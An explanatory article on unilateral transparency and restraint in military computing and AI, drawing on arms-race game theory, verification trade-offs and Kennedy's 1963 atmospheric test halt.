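# Unilateral Transparency and Restraint in Military Computing

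## What one-sided transparency and restraint mean

Unilateral transparency and restraint in military computing are steps a government takes to show rivals what it has, or to limit what it builds and uses, without a prior agreement that the rivals will do the same. Military computing here covers hardware, software and AI models that can serve military or intelligence ends, including those that firms build for civilian customers. Examples include supercomputers that simulate nuclear explosions, operating system flaws that a spy agency could use to break in, and language models that help staff officers plan.

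A government with military computing assets and a watchful rival can publish or limit something now, wait for an agreement so that both sides move together, or stay silent and keep building. If it waits, the agreement may never come. Coe and Vaynman observe in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020) that arms control has been exceedingly rare in history. They blame the problem of monitoring, which has to reveal enough to prove compliance without revealing so much that it endangers the inspected state.

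Unilateral restraint is also rare, at least in war. Lamberth and Scharre, in *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence*, cite the political scientist James Morrow, who reached this conclusion after studying violations of the laws of war in 48 wars between states from 1900 to 1991. He found that violations by one side almost always led to violations by the other. The pressure to respond in kind is strongest in wartime, so the finding is weaker evidence about peacetime steps such as publishing a testing policy.

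### Publishing, revealing and limiting

A transparency measure is a standing practice that lets outsiders see what a state has, builds or permits. *AI and International Stability* (2021), a report from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), suggests such a measure for AI, in which militaries could publish how they test and evaluate it without disclosing what any particular system can do. The American armed forces already do something similar with legal reviews of new weapons. They urge everyone to conduct strict reviews but do not share their own reviews of specific weapons.

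A disclosure is the release of a single fact, such as the location of a data centre. A government can stop issuing a yearly report whenever it likes, but it cannot take back a fact it has disclosed. An intelligence agency makes a disclosure when it finds a flaw in a widely used program and tells the maker, so that the maker can fix it. Puscas, in *Confidence-Building Measures for Artificial Intelligence*, a study for the UN's disarmament research institute, lists the responsible reporting of software flaws among the voluntary measures that the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe adopted in 2016.

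A restraint measure is a limit that a state places on what it develops, tests, deploys or uses. The 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, a periodic statement of American nuclear policy, included a commitment to human control over nuclear weapons, which Lamberth and Scharre count among the United States' unilateral policy statements on military AI. That commitment both sets a limit and makes it public. A secret limit may prevent accidents, but it cannot reassure a rival. States can also publish information without limiting themselves, and this may reassure or frighten a rival, depending on what the information reveals.

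### How much depends on the rival's answer

An unconditional step stays in effect whatever the rival does. For example, during the First World War Germany recalled its sawback bayonet, which had teeth along the spine, without any formal agreement that its enemies would give up anything.

A step can also take effect immediately and lapse if the rival does not respond. The closest historical precedent is a set of declarations about the 1925 Geneva Protocol, which banned poison gas in war. Lamberth and Scharre recount that Britain, France and the Soviet Union declared before ratifying the protocol that it would stop being binding if any country failed to comply. The protocol was a treaty, and the trigger was a violation rather than a failure to respond. But a government can write a similar clause into its own policy. For example, it could suspend a class of tests for a year and renew the suspension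 only if the rival suspends too.

The most cautious form is an offer that takes effect only if the rival matches it. On 6 December 2026 Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, wrote that the American AI industry should not pause development unless the pause was part of a global move that included China. According to AsiaOne's *Anthropic CEO says US should only pause AI development if China does too* (2026), Amodei rated the chances of China joining as "very low" but thought the attempt worth making. The pause would also have to be verifiable, as Betz reports in *Anthropic CEO backs AI pause on one condition* (2026). Amodei does not set American policy, but a government could make a similar offer. Because nothing changes until the rival acts, such an offer carries little risk, but it is also weak proof of restraint.

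A state that attaches conditions to its transparency or restraint needs to know whether its rival has met them. Such an arrangement depends on reciprocation, a matching step by the rival, and usually on verification, in which others check that a state is doing what it says.

### How a step looks from the other side

A security dilemma arises when steps one state takes for its own safety make others feel less safe and prompt them to arm. Jervis (1978), in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, illustrates it with the British and German navies before the First World War. Britain needed a fleet large enough to keep its shipping lanes open, but such a fleet could also raid coasts and cut off trade, so it threatened other maritime countries whatever Britain intended. When Germany built a powerful navy of its own, the British foreign secretary, Sir Edward Grey, complained that German superiority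 at sea would let the German army conquer Britain, while no British naval victory would bring Britain any nearer to Berlin. Jervis calls the British position half correct. Germany did build its navy against Britain, but the British often forgot that German colonies and trade were vulnerable to the British fleet.

Even well-intentioned leaders cannot bind their successors, so a rival that trusts today's government may still arm against the next one. The strength of that fear depends on how much each side would lose if exploited by the other, a relationship that game theory can make exact.

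Strategic ambiguity, a rival's uncertainty about a state's capabilities or intentions, makes the dilemma harder to escape. A government may create it deliberately, for example by hiding a weakness or letting an opponent overrate its strength. It can also result from ordinary secrecy, or from technology that outsiders cannot inspect. Ambiguity can make a rival cautious or lead it to plan for the worst.

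In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) discuss the fear that advanced AI might give the United States a decisive strategic advantage, a lead so large that a state could impose its will on rivals and keep that position. They think it far from clear that AI could provide such a lead. But the fear alone might tempt a government into a preventive attack, one meant to stop a rival from gaining a future advantage.

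A confidence-building measure is a step, such as a notification or a hotline, meant to reduce misunderstanding between states without necessarily limiting weapons. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed to set up a hotline in June 1963, less than a year after the Cuban Missile Crisis. The term "confidence-building measure" entered diplomatic language after 1975, when 35 states meeting in Helsinki agreed to exchange information about major military activities. CNAS and Puscas both accept that one state can adopt such a measure alone. Yet Puscas also holds that states must develop and apply the underlying procedures jointly if they want trust to follow, so a government that announces a measure alone cannot ensure that a rival believes it.

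Whether other states believe a signal depends heavily on how costly it is to the sender. A government that calls its AI programme defensive is engaging in cheap talk, because a government planning an attack would say the same thing at no extra cost. A costly signal is an act that reveals or changes a state's intentions because a state with other intentions would find it too costly. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, counts political and reputational costs as well as money. It distinguishes four kinds of signal by how and when the sender incurs the cost: tying hands, sunk costs, installment costs and reducible costs.

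CSET includes unilateral AI policy statements among the possible signals because breaking a promise made in front of voters and allies does a government damage. Many statements don't meet that standard. CNAS warns that a state that proclaims AI ethics while using AI for repression at home can lose credibility and weaken the norm.

### Why computing is harder to read than missiles

Military computing leaves fewer visible traces than a missile force, which needs silos, factories and test flights. Under the SALT agreements of the 1970s, the United States and the Soviet Union relied on their own intelligence services to look for such traces and check each other's compliance.

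*The GPT Dilemma* (Hickey, 2024) examines the difficulty for foundation models, the large general-purpose AI models that developers adapt to many tasks. It starts with the data, algorithms and compute that go into these models. Compute is processing power, which for AI training means the number of arithmetic operations a computer performs. All three are useful for nearly everything. For example, the machines that run a climate model can also run simulations for military planning.

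An observer who knows that a state has a general-purpose model still knows little about what the state wants it for. A model trained to assist with medical diagnosis could help sort casualties on a battlefield, and a customer-service model could process intelligence reports. When converting a technology from civilian to military use is slow and expensive, outsiders have time to notice, but general-purpose models can be converted quickly and cheaply.

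Weapons with AI are no easier to judge from the outside. Lamberth and Scharre point out that a "smart" weapon can look much like a "dumb" one of the same type, because even if its sensors are visible, its algorithm is not. Inspections are of limited use, since the owner can update the software after the inspectors leave, much faster than it could build another missile. Lamberth and Scharre consider devices that monitor continuously for changes, and chips with the permitted code fixed in the hardware. With continuous monitoring, however, if a military improved its software just before a conflict, other states might interpret the alert as a sign of cheating.

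Private firms lead AI development, which also makes it hard to tell how advanced a state is, as Romansky notes in *Lessons from the EU on Confidence-Building Measures around Artificial Intelligence* (2025). Many models are opaque even to the people who build them. Foreign militaries may not distinguish between firms and the state. According to research cited by Patell and Guest, Chinese military researchers reacted to AlphaGo, the Google DeepMind program that surpassed human players at the board game Go, by treating the company's capabilities as an extension of American state power. An American firm's product launch can therefore worry a rival's defence ministry even if the US government had nothing to do with it.

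Hardware is a partial exception, because training frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, takes large concentrations of specialised chips. Hickey considers compute the most promising ingredient for telling civilian from military work. But a finished model needs far less computing to run than to train, and people can copy, leak or steal it. AI may also eventually reduce the uncertainty it now creates. CNAS raises the possibility that better intelligence analysis could make military strength easier to judge.

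### Reasons for acting alone

Supporters of one-sided steps argue that a better-informed rival is less likely to misjudge. If a navy announces that its crewless ships will fire only if fired upon, for example, a foreign captain has less to guess. CNAS likens such a declaration to telling other drivers which side of the road you will drive on, which works without a treaty as long as everyone wants to avoid a crash.

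One argument for one-sided restraint is that it could reduce accidents caused by haste. Militaries that fear falling behind may cut testing short and field unreliable AI, which gives their rivals a reason to hurry too. CNAS describes this pattern as a "race to the bottom" on safety. A state that visibly insists on thorough testing gives its rivals less reason to rush.

Other states may also follow one state's example. The United States has published ethical principles for military AI, a policy on autonomy in weapons and a political declaration on military AI use. Lamberth and Scharre accept that these documents do not constrain anyone else, but think they can influence how other states expect militaries to use AI.

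Some steps benefit the country that takes them whatever its rival does. A government that wants humans in charge of its nuclear weapons for its own reasons doesn't need to verify what others do first. Officials can also cite published principles when they press for safer practice inside their own bureaucracy. Patell and Guest go further and treat reassurance itself as self-interest, because a preventive war with a near-equal would be extremely damaging to the United States even if it stood a good chance of winning.

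### Reasons against

The usual objection is that a state that acts alone loses an advantage over its rivals. Romansky describes states that refuse to restrict themselves while rivals remain free to exploit AI fully. Americans who wanted a crash programme to build the hydrogen bomb reasoned similarly, believing that catastrophe was nearly certain if the Soviet Union got it first. Openness can also pass on skills, and CNAS concedes that an adversary who learns from published testing methods may field more effective weapons.

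Information that reassures a rival may also help it attack. Coe and Vaynman describe this trade-off for arms control inspections, and it also applies to voluntary publication. The location of a data centre, for example, is useful both to a worried neighbour and to anyone planning to attack it.

Critics also worry about bargaining power, since a government cannot trade what it has already given away. *Future of Arms Control In Its Past*, from the American defence think tank CSBA, describes how the Biden administration agreed in 2021 to a five-year extension, without conditions, of New START, the treaty that capped American and Russian long-range nuclear forces. Some experts, including the diplomat Victoria Nuland, had earlier called for a shorter extension that depended on Russia negotiating in good faith about weapons the treaty left out. The extension was not formally unilateral, because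 Russia had to consent to it, but the complaint about lost leverage is the same.

Finally, the rival may promise to follow and then cheat. The National Institute for Public Policy in the United States (NIPP, 2026) argues that Washington is reluctant to act on violations because it wants to protect the arms control process, and that it keeps to the substance and spirit of agreements long after its opponents have abandoned both. Democracies may be particularly exposed because, according to CNAS, they often have rigorous internal procedures to ensure that the state honours what it has signed.

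## How a rival's incentives change the value of going first

If a government limits its own AI programme, its rival may follow or may speed up to take advantage. Which happens depends largely on what the rival gains from each choice. Game theorists assign numbers to these gains to work out which response would benefit the rival most. In a RAND paper, *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) did this for two countries trying to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), which they define as AI that can substitute for human thinking on most or all economic and military tasks.

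### A race for one prize

Each country chooses once, without knowing the other's choice, between moving cautiously and racing, which means moving faster with less attention to risk. Exactly one country then builds AGI and wins a prize worth A. The loser can still adopt the technology later, so it receives B, which is normally less than A. Countries moving at the same pace have equal chances of winning. If only one races, the cautious country still wins with probability x, which is less than one half. If either races, both lose c, whoever wins. Here c represents the harm from misuse, loss of control over the system and instability between great powers.

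Suppose, for illustration, that A is 10, B is 4 and x is 0.3. A cautious country facing a racer expects 0.3 × 10 + 0.7 × 4 = 5.8, minus c. The racer expects 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 4 = 8.2, minus c. Two countries at the same pace each expect 7, minus c if they are racing.

| Own choice | Rival's choice | Own payoff | With c = 1 | With c = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Caution | Caution | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| Caution | Racing | 5.8 − c | 4.8 | 3.8 |
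| Racing | Caution | 8.2 − c | 7.2 | 6.2 |
| Racing | Racing | 7 − c | 6 | 5 |

With c = 1, racing is the better choice whether the rival is cautious (7.2 against 7) or races (6 against 4.8). Both countries therefore race and get 6, although both would get 7 if both were cautious, which makes this a prisoner's dilemma. With c = 2, caution is the best answer to caution (7 against 6.2), but racing is still the best answer to racing (5 against 3.8). Mutual caution and mutual racing are then both stable, since neither country gains by switching alone.

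Racing dominates when (0.5 − x)(A − B) is greater than c. The left-hand side is the amount a country adds to its expected prize by racing against a cautious rival, here 0.2 × 6 = 1.2. If the likely winner credibly promised to share more of the benefits, so that B rose from 4 to 7, racing would add only 0.6, and mutual caution would be stable even at c = 1.

At c = 2 a country still has to guess what its rival will do. Choosing caution gains it 0.8 if the rival is cautious and loses it 1.2 if the rival races. So it should choose caution only if it thinks the chance of a cautious rival is above 60 per cent, or in general above 1.2 divided by c.

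In *Arms Races and Negotiations*, Baliga and Sjöström (2004) studied two players who almost certainly prefer that neither acquires new weapons, though there is a small chance that either will arm no matter what. Under some conditions, that chance is enough to make an arms race certain. But if it is small enough, cheap talk can bring the probability of a race close to zero, so talk can be useful when both sides probably want the same outcome.

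Abraham and colleagues also let the countries choose again and again until AGI arrives, earning income from ordinary AI in the meantime. Let p be the chance that a round passes without AGI, C what a country earns in such a round when both are cautious, and F what it earns by racing against a cautious rival. If each country keeps to one pace throughout, mutual caution is stable when

(1 − p)/p × [(0.5 − x)(A − B) − c] < C − F.

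At c = 1 the bracket equals 0.2. Caution then needs to earn about 0.02 more per round than racing if AGI has a 10 per cent chance of arriving in each round, and 0.2 more if the chance is 50 per cent. Restraint becomes harder to sustain as governments come to believe that AGI is close, and caution does not necessarily earn more than racing in this model.

The model assumes that the two countries are identical, that AGI is certain to arrive, and that both governments have the same view of the danger. The last assumption is probably the most important for a government thinking of acting alone. If that government rates the danger at 2 while its rival rates it at 1, the rival races regardless, and the worried government does better by racing too. It would have to convince the rival that the danger is greater before it could benefit from its own restraint.

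### Moving first in full view

Abraham and colleagues leave open what happens when governments move one after the other. The next calculation extends RAND's model by having one state choose first, publicly and irreversibly.

At c = 2, a rival that sees the first state choose caution gets 7 by doing the same and 6.2 by racing, so it also chooses caution. If the first state races, the rival races too. The first state therefore gets 7 from caution and 5 from racing, so it chooses caution. Going first removes the uncertainty about the other's choice that could have led both countries to race.

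At c = 1, the rival responds to the same caution by racing, because it gets 7.2 by racing and only 7 by holding back. The first state gets 4.8 instead of the 6 it could have had by racing, so its restraint lowers its own payoff by 1.2 and raises its rival's by the same amount. From the outside, it may be hard to tell whether a rival puts the danger at 1 or 2.

The result changes if the first step is reversible. Suppose, still at c = 1, that the first state can detect racing at once and resume racing without having lost ground. The rival then gets 7 by following and 6 by provoking a race, so it follows. But once the rival has committed to caution, the first state would gain by breaking its promise, getting 7.2 instead of 7. The ability to reverse protects the first state from exploitation but gives the rival a reason not to trust it. Something outside the game, such as a public pledge that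 would be damaging to break, has to hold the first state to its promise.

Speed of detection matters just as much when a race unfolds over time. In Fudenberg and Koh's *Racing to Ruin* (2026), two firms advance a technology until each decides to stop for good, and every further advance by the leader risks a disaster that ends all profits. If each firm sees the other stop immediately, neither continues past a certain point, because a firm that stops there knows its rival will notice and stop too. If the firms learn of a stop too slowly, they can end up racing forever, which makes disaster certain.

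Faster detection can also discourage early stopping. When firms have only moderate trust that their rival is rational, faster detection means they lose less by waiting for proof that the other has stopped, so each wants to stop second. Early stopping becomes possible again once detection is fast enough. Fudenberg and Koh modelled companies, but they note that the model may also apply to countries such as the United States and China.

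Secret progress makes mutual restraint harder to sustain. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), firms' internal capabilities become visible only after a delay. A longer delay makes breaking restraint more attractive, because a firm can build a larger lead before its rival can respond.

### When a second racer adds to the danger

In RAND's game, the cost is the same whether one country races or both do. A second extension of the model sets the cost at 1.5 if one country races and 3 if both do.

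A cautious country facing a racer now gets 5.8 − 1.5 = 4.3, while the racer gets 6.7. Two racers get 4 each, and two cautious countries still get 7 each. Caution is therefore the better choice whether the rival is cautious (7 against 6.7) or racing (4.3 against 4). A government in this position should hold back even if it can't trust its rival or verify what the rival does, although it would still much prefer the rival to hold back too.

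For this to work, the first racer must add more than 1.2 to the shared cost, and the second must add more than 1.2 on top of that. Suppose instead that the shared cost is 1 if one country races and 2.5 if both do. Each country then prefers to race if the other holds back (7.2 against 7) and to hold back if the other races (4.8 against 4.5). Game theorists call this a game of chicken. A country that commits to racing can force its rival to hold back, while a country that commits to restraint gets 4.8 and its rival gets 7.2.

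How much danger a second racer adds is an important factual question. If any programme might leak a weapon or lose control of a system, two reckless programmes could be roughly twice as dangerous as one. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, however, only the most advanced technology creates risk, so a close follower adds none. Someone who sees AI that way cannot cite the extra danger of a second racer as a reason to act alone.

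Other researchers have changed the payoffs. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) builds partly on RAND's game and calculates how harmful a race must be before pausing serves a state's interest. In a later RAND paper, *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, Root (2026) starts with a bleaker game between the United States and China, in which cooperation brings the most economic growth but sabotage is the dominant strategy. Adding "wonder weapons", repeated play and pre-emptive strikes made the rivalry less stable. Conditions for cooperation could appear once Root included shared risks that build up over time, such as misuse and AI systems that pursue the wrong goals.

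### Showing a rival how strong you are

The two countries in RAND's model know each other's position exactly. Real governments often misjudge how far ahead or behind a rival is, and a transparency measure could correct those misjudgments. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) examines whether correcting them would make a race safer.

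In their model, two states compete to deploy a dangerous new technology. Each has a capability that it cannot change, and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. Safety reduces performance one for one, so a state with capability 1.2 that chooses safety of 0.5 competes with a performance of 0.7. The winner deploys the technology, and its safety level is the probability that deployment succeeds. Otherwise a disaster hits both states. A state with performance k beats one with performance k′ with probability

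e^(mk) / (e^(mk) + e^(mk′)).

The number m measures decisiveness, or how much a small lead improves a state's chance of winning. With a performance lead of 0.1, a state wins about 52 per cent of the time when m is 1, 65 per cent when m is 6, and 88 per cent when m is 20.

Revealing both sides' capabilities can raise or lower risk. States that discover a wide gap have less reason to compete, so they can take more precautions. States that discover they are nearly equal may cut safety sharply, because a little extra performance could decide the race. The risk-reducing effect is stronger when decisiveness is low, since cutting safety then adds little to a state's chance of winning. Near-equals have much more to gain from recklessness when decisiveness is high.

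Emery-Xu and colleagues simulated a race between strongly hostile states whose capabilities ranged from 0 to 1.44. When both capabilities were public, the race was safer below m = 6 and more dangerous above it than when each state knew only its own. The threshold is 6 only for those settings, and the wider range of capabilities also affects the result. A race in which neither state knows even its own capability is never riskier than one in which each knows only its own, because neither state can tell whether cutting corners would help.

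Emery-Xu and colleagues expect decisiveness to be low early in a field's development and high near the end. In 1939 and 1940, for example, estimates of the uranium needed for an atomic bomb ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and scientists still published important results on fission. By 1942 the estimates had narrowed, and the United States was drastically increasing its spending. On this reasoning, a government has a better case for publishing its capabilities while nobody yet knows what will work.

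The paper uses the missile race of the 1950s as an example of the harm secrecy can do. The Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted that his factories were "turning out missiles like sausages". He hoped to discourage the Americans, but he offered no proof, and the United States Air Force already believed it was far behind. The Americans built quickly. By 1961 they had 40 intercontinental missiles and had learned that the Soviet Union had only four.

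In the satellite race, by contrast, the Americans learned from the Soviet launch of Sputnik in October 1957 that their rival was close to them or ahead, and they hurried to launch their own satellite by January 1958. Emery-Xu and colleagues chose these cases as illustrations, so the cases do not test the theory. The model also does not directly cover one-sided transparency, because either both states see each other's capabilities or neither does, and the states cannot choose which.

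The choice to disclose can itself reveal information, as *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals* (Ding, 2026) shows for AI laboratories. A laboratory with solid evidence that its technology is dangerous can issue a public warning, which makes racing look riskier, much as a higher c does in RAND's game. But the warning also suggests that the laboratory has made enough progress to find the danger, and this may persuade a rival to speed up. Laboratories with valuable leads therefore stay silent more often, so a warning is weaker evidence of progress than it first appears.

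Ding also finds that a warning can be worthwhile even when it provokes a rival. If the laboratory's only reward is a lower risk of a shared accident, voluntary warnings reduce that risk overall. Subsidies for reporting can undo this result by paying laboratories to issue warnings that provoke more danger than they prevent. The model excludes direct evidence of capability, such as test scores, and a real warning that included such evidence could be more provocative.

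### Proving compliance without exposing weakness

The Soviet Union might have calmed the missile race by revealing that it had only four missiles, but it would also have told its enemy how weak it was. Coe and Vaynman model this trade-off with one state that may arm secretly and another that tries to detect the arming. In their model, an agreement must be transparent enough that cheating is likely enough to be caught, and secure enough that the monitoring state does not learn so much that it prefers to attack or build up.

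The transparency requirement depends on how quickly a state can arm. Leaving aside the discounting of future gains, a state has no reason to cheat when

[λ + τ(1 − λ)] × S ≥ λG − k.

Here λ is the chance that an attempt to arm succeeds in a given period, and τ is the chance that the other side catches a failed attempt. S is the benefit of the agreement that a cheat would forfeit, G is the gain from new arms compared with the punishment for cheating, and k is the cost of trying. Suppose, using invented numbers, that S is 5, G is 20 and k is 1. A 50 per cent chance of detection is then enough to deter arming if attempts succeed 20 per cent of the time, but detection has to be certain if they succeed 30 per cent of the time. This example illustrates why a capability that a state can acquire quickly needs much closer monitoring.

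If spies and satellites can detect enough, the states can make what Coe and Vaynman call a closed deal, without inspectors. Otherwise the arming state must open itself to inspection, which can assure its rival that it is complying but might also reveal other secrets. Capabilities that are small, quick to produce or similar to civilian products require more intrusive inspection. Warships are therefore easier to limit than cyber weapons with a similar military effect. Inspecting a civilian plant in a country with a free press reveals fewer of these secrets than inspecting a military base in a closed state.

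Without this trade-off, some agreement would always be possible, however strong the temptation to cheat. The arming state could accept enough monitoring to make cheating pointless, and both sides would save the cost of an arms race. Coe and Vaynman argue that the obstacle is that states cannot promise not to exploit what they learn from monitoring. They therefore reject the common view that secrecy alone prevents arms control.

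Iraq is their clearest example. It had suspended its programmes for nuclear, biological and chemical weapons by 1996, but obstructed the most intrusive inspections because it feared that the United States would use them to help overthrow Saddam Hussein. The remaining inspections could not convince Washington that the programmes were over. Between the world wars, Britain similarly resisted inspections that might have revealed its military weaknesses, while France wanted them as proof that Germany remained weaker. The powers did limit large warships, because their spies could count them.

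Coe and Vaynman's model is about agreements, but it also applies to a state acting alone. Without a deal, the arming state stays closed, since opening up would expose it without bringing any reward. Even a voluntary report may let a rival infer things the report omits. For simplicity, the model treats arming and openness as yes-or-no choices and leaves out the cost of inspections and domestic politics. In a later book, Vaynman argues that leadership changes and social unrest can create opportunities for arms control by making adversaries less certain about what to expect.

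In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2025) apply the trade-off to AI. They think arms control for AI in general is unlikely to succeed, because civilian and military AI are hard to tell apart. They are more hopeful about limiting superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability), where they think states could accept a less favourable trade-off.

### When doubt deters an attack

Openness can encourage a weak state to arm. In *Strategic Ambiguity and Arms Proliferation*, Baliga and Sjöström (2008) model a big power with advanced weapons and a small power that might be acquiring them. The small power decides whether to invest in weapons and whether to admit inspectors, who never make mistakes. The big power then decides whether to attack. It may be a dove that never attacks, a hawk that attacks regardless, or an opportunist that attacks if it believes the small power is unarmed.

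If opportunists can always find out whether a small power is armed, being unarmed invites attack, so it invests in weapons if it can afford them. If it keeps inspectors out, opportunists cannot be sure whether it is armed, and some of them hold back. Weapons are then less valuable to it, because hidden weapons help only once an attack has begun and lack the deterrent effect of visible ones. The small power can therefore rely on uncertainty instead of arming.

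The benefit to the big power depends on what weapons cost:

- If they are so expensive that the small power would not buy them even under full inspection, the big power gains nothing from ambiguity.
- At a somewhat lower cost, ambiguity reduces investment enough for doves, hawks and opportunists all to prefer it.
- If they are cheap, the small power will probably arm anyway, and at least some opportunists would rather know the truth.

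Applied to military computing, this suggests that ambiguity is more likely to discourage a state that must train its own advanced AI models than one that can cheaply copy somebody else's. But the model was not made for AI, and several of its assumptions fit AI rivalry poorly. In it, only one state can attack and only the other can arm, whereas the United States and China can do both. It also relies on a small chance that the weaker state is a "crazy" type that might, for example, share weapons with terrorists. If the weaker state is armed, it keeps quiet because revealing its weapons would make it look like that type.

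Doubt also leads to mistakes. An opportunist may attack a small power without knowing that it has weapons that would have deterred the attack. Saddam Hussein's ambiguity about Iraq's weapons did not prevent the 2003 invasion. According to research that Baliga and Sjöström cite, he refused to remove all doubt because he thought admitting that Iraq had none would embolden his enemies.

Hummel (2015), in *Strategic ambiguity about military capacity with multiple adversaries*, considers a country with one adversary that would attack if the country looked weak and another that would attack if the country seemed to be growing strong. Any clear statement about its strength might provoke one of them. Whether ambiguity is stable depends on how hawkish the adversaries are and how good their intelligence is.

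### Laggards that cut corners

If a leading state slows down to make its technology safer, a state behind it may deploy something less safe. In *Safety Not Guaranteed* (2022), Stafford, Trager and Dafoe modelled two states that learn about a technology over time. In each period, each state can deploy what it has or wait until it understands the technology better. A more powerful version is more likely to win the competition but also to cause a disaster that harms both states. Each state knows the other's progress.

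A state that trails its rival usually waits if it has little chance of winning or could tolerate losing. It is dangerous when it is highly hostile to the leader and close enough behind to win with inferior technology, because it then has a reason to gamble before it knows how to use that technology safely. If it catches up, it can achieve the same performance at lower risk, and the danger to both states may fall.

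This seems to conflict with the finding of Emery-Xu and colleagues that closely matched rivals can be the most reckless. The two papers, which share an author, Robert Trager, make different assumptions about time. In the model by Emery-Xu and colleagues, states choose their safety level once, and more safety reduces their performance in the race. In the model by Stafford and colleagues, a state level with its rival can wait for better knowledge and still hope to win. A government judging whether a close race is safe therefore needs to know whether waiting is a real option for both sides.

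In the same model, partial improvements in safety can increase the total risk. In one simulation with fairly low hostility, states deployed their most powerful versions throughout the race if each attempt had less than about a 17 per cent chance of causing disaster. When the chance rose above about 20 per cent, they held back, and the total risk fell. A leader that shares safety research might therefore make each deployment safer but increase the total risk, because its rival becomes willing to deploy sooner. This is less likely when hostility is high, since states may already be using their riskiest technology.

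Stafford and colleagues assume that knowledge advances at a fixed rate and that research effort costs nothing, so a state cannot catch up by spending more. They also assume that both states would rather lose than suffer a disaster, and that hostility stays fixed throughout the race, although a policy of reassurance might reduce it. They find that lower hostility never increases the minimum risk of disaster, whereas safer technology and a narrower gap between the states can each raise or lower it.

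## American nuclear restraint that Moscow matched, 1963 and 1991

Formal models of arms races often treat the hostility between two states as fixed. In the early 1960s the American psychologist Charles Osgood looked for a way to reduce it without a treaty or surrender. He saw the arms race as a system in which each side's threats provoke equal threats from the other, and thought the same process could run in reverse. One government would announce and take a small conciliatory step and invite the other to reciprocate. If the other did, the first would take a larger step. Osgood described this method, which he called Graduated Reciprocation in Tension-Reduction (GRIT), in his book *An Alternative to War or Surrender* (1962).

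### Osgood's rules

Osgood's first four rules protect the government that begins:

1. Keep enough nuclear weapons to retaliate against a nuclear attack.
2. Keep enough conventional forces to meet a conventional attack.
3. Begin with steps that carry little risk, and accept more risk only as the rival reciprocates.
4. Spread the steps across different fields and regions, so that they do not add up to a weakness in one place.

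The other six are meant to make a reply more likely:

5. Present each step as part of a deliberate policy of reducing tension.
6. Announce it publicly before carrying it out.
7. Invite the rival to respond, but let it choose how.
8. Carry out the step on schedule, whether or not the rival has promised anything.
9. Keep taking such steps for a considerable time even if no reply comes.
10. Choose steps that are unambiguous and that the rival can check.

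In October 1961 Osgood explained his criteria to Tocsin, a student disarmament group at Harvard. *Osgood Urges Tocsin to Continue Pursuit* (1961) mentions two possible steps: withdrawing from some foreign bases, and making the American early warning system work in both directions, to show that the United States did not intend to strike first. In a small exchange earlier that year, the Soviet Union had returned the survivors of an American RB-47 spy plane, Kennedy had repeated that U-2 spy flights were over, and newspapers in each country had begun to portray the other more favourably.

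GRIT differs from a conditional offer such as Dario Amodei's proposed AI pause, because Osgood wanted the first government to act before it knew whether its rival would reciprocate. His early steps are small enough that misjudging the rival would do little harm, but a step that risks little is also a weak signal. According to Matthew Bunn of Harvard's Belfer Center, Osgood wanted each step to be small and reversible enough to leave American security intact, yet large enough to matter.

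### Kennedy's halt to atmospheric tests

According to Bunn, Kennedy knew Osgood's book. He first applied something like its method to nuclear testing, where an earlier pause had failed. As CNA's *Working with the Adversary* (2023) recounts, the Soviet Union declared on 31 March 1958 that it would stop testing if the United States and Britain did the same while the three negotiated a ban. The pause began seven months later, after many hurried tests, and ended when Khrushchev abruptly resumed testing in 1961.

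On 10 June 1963, in a speech at American University in Washington, Kennedy announced that the United States would not test nuclear weapons in the atmosphere as long as other states did not. "We will not be the first to resume," he said, as quoted by the Council on Foreign Relations. The pledge took effect immediately but did not cover underground tests, and Kennedy said it was no substitute for a binding treaty. According to the State Department's Office of the Historian, he also announced in the speech that high-level talks on a comprehensive test ban would soon begin in Moscow.

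The first Soviet replies were symbolic. *Strategic Reassurance* (The Diplomat, 2014) reports that the government newspapers *Izvestia* and *Pravda*, with a combined circulation of ten million, printed the speech in full, which they rarely did for a Western leader. Moscow also switched off its radio jammers so Russians could hear a recording on Voice of America, the US government's foreign broadcaster. On 11 June the Soviet Union dropped its objection to a US-backed plan to send UN observers to the civil war in Yemen. Khrushchev then matched Kennedy's halt. On 20 June the two governments agreed on the hotline between Washington and Moscow.

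In July 1963 Khrushchev accepted a test ban that still allowed underground tests, as ADST (2016), an American archive of interviews with diplomats, recounts. This was the largest Soviet concession. The Western powers wanted strict checks on any comprehensive ban, because a small underground explosion can pass for an earthquake, but the Soviet Union resisted inspections on its territory. The West had long been willing to ban atmospheric tests and leave out underground ones, because instruments outside the Soviet Union could detect tests in the atmosphere. American, British and Soviet negotiators met in Moscow on 15 July, initialled the Limited Test Ban Treaty on 25 July and signed it on 5 August.

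The treaty needed no inspectors, so it was a closed deal in Coe and Vaynman's sense. But it had a large gap, because both powers could still test underground, and critics argued that the treaty had made underground testing legitimate.

### Whether the speech brought about the treaty

In "The Kennedy Experiment", the sociologist Amitai Etzioni treated these months as a test of the theory behind GRIT. If mistrust keeps an arms race going, gestures should reduce tension even when they barely change the military balance, which should then make negotiation easier. The events of June to August fit that sequence. Kennedy's first step gave up little, and Khrushchev's replies were mostly symbolic too, but after years of failed talks, negotiators completed a treaty in three weeks.

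By autumn the exchange was slowing. Etzioni thought the American government had begun to worry that public hopes were too high, and that allies, especially West Germany, were uneasy. Some Americans had objected from the start, and one Ohio newspaper called the speech an "appeasement cue". Still, according to Russia Matters, in the months after the treaty each side announced cuts in military spending and in the production of material for nuclear weapons, and pulled back a modest number of troops from Central Europe.

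The rival explanation is that both governments already wanted a treaty. Eisenhower had sought a comprehensive test ban since 1958, and Kennedy decided to continue that policy within three months of taking office, according to a history from the Hoover Institution. An essay in The New York Review of Books attributes the treaty to two other causes, the shock of the Cuban Missile Crisis in October 1962 and the political desperation of Khrushchev, who needed relief from the cost of the arms race to raise living standards and protect his reforms.

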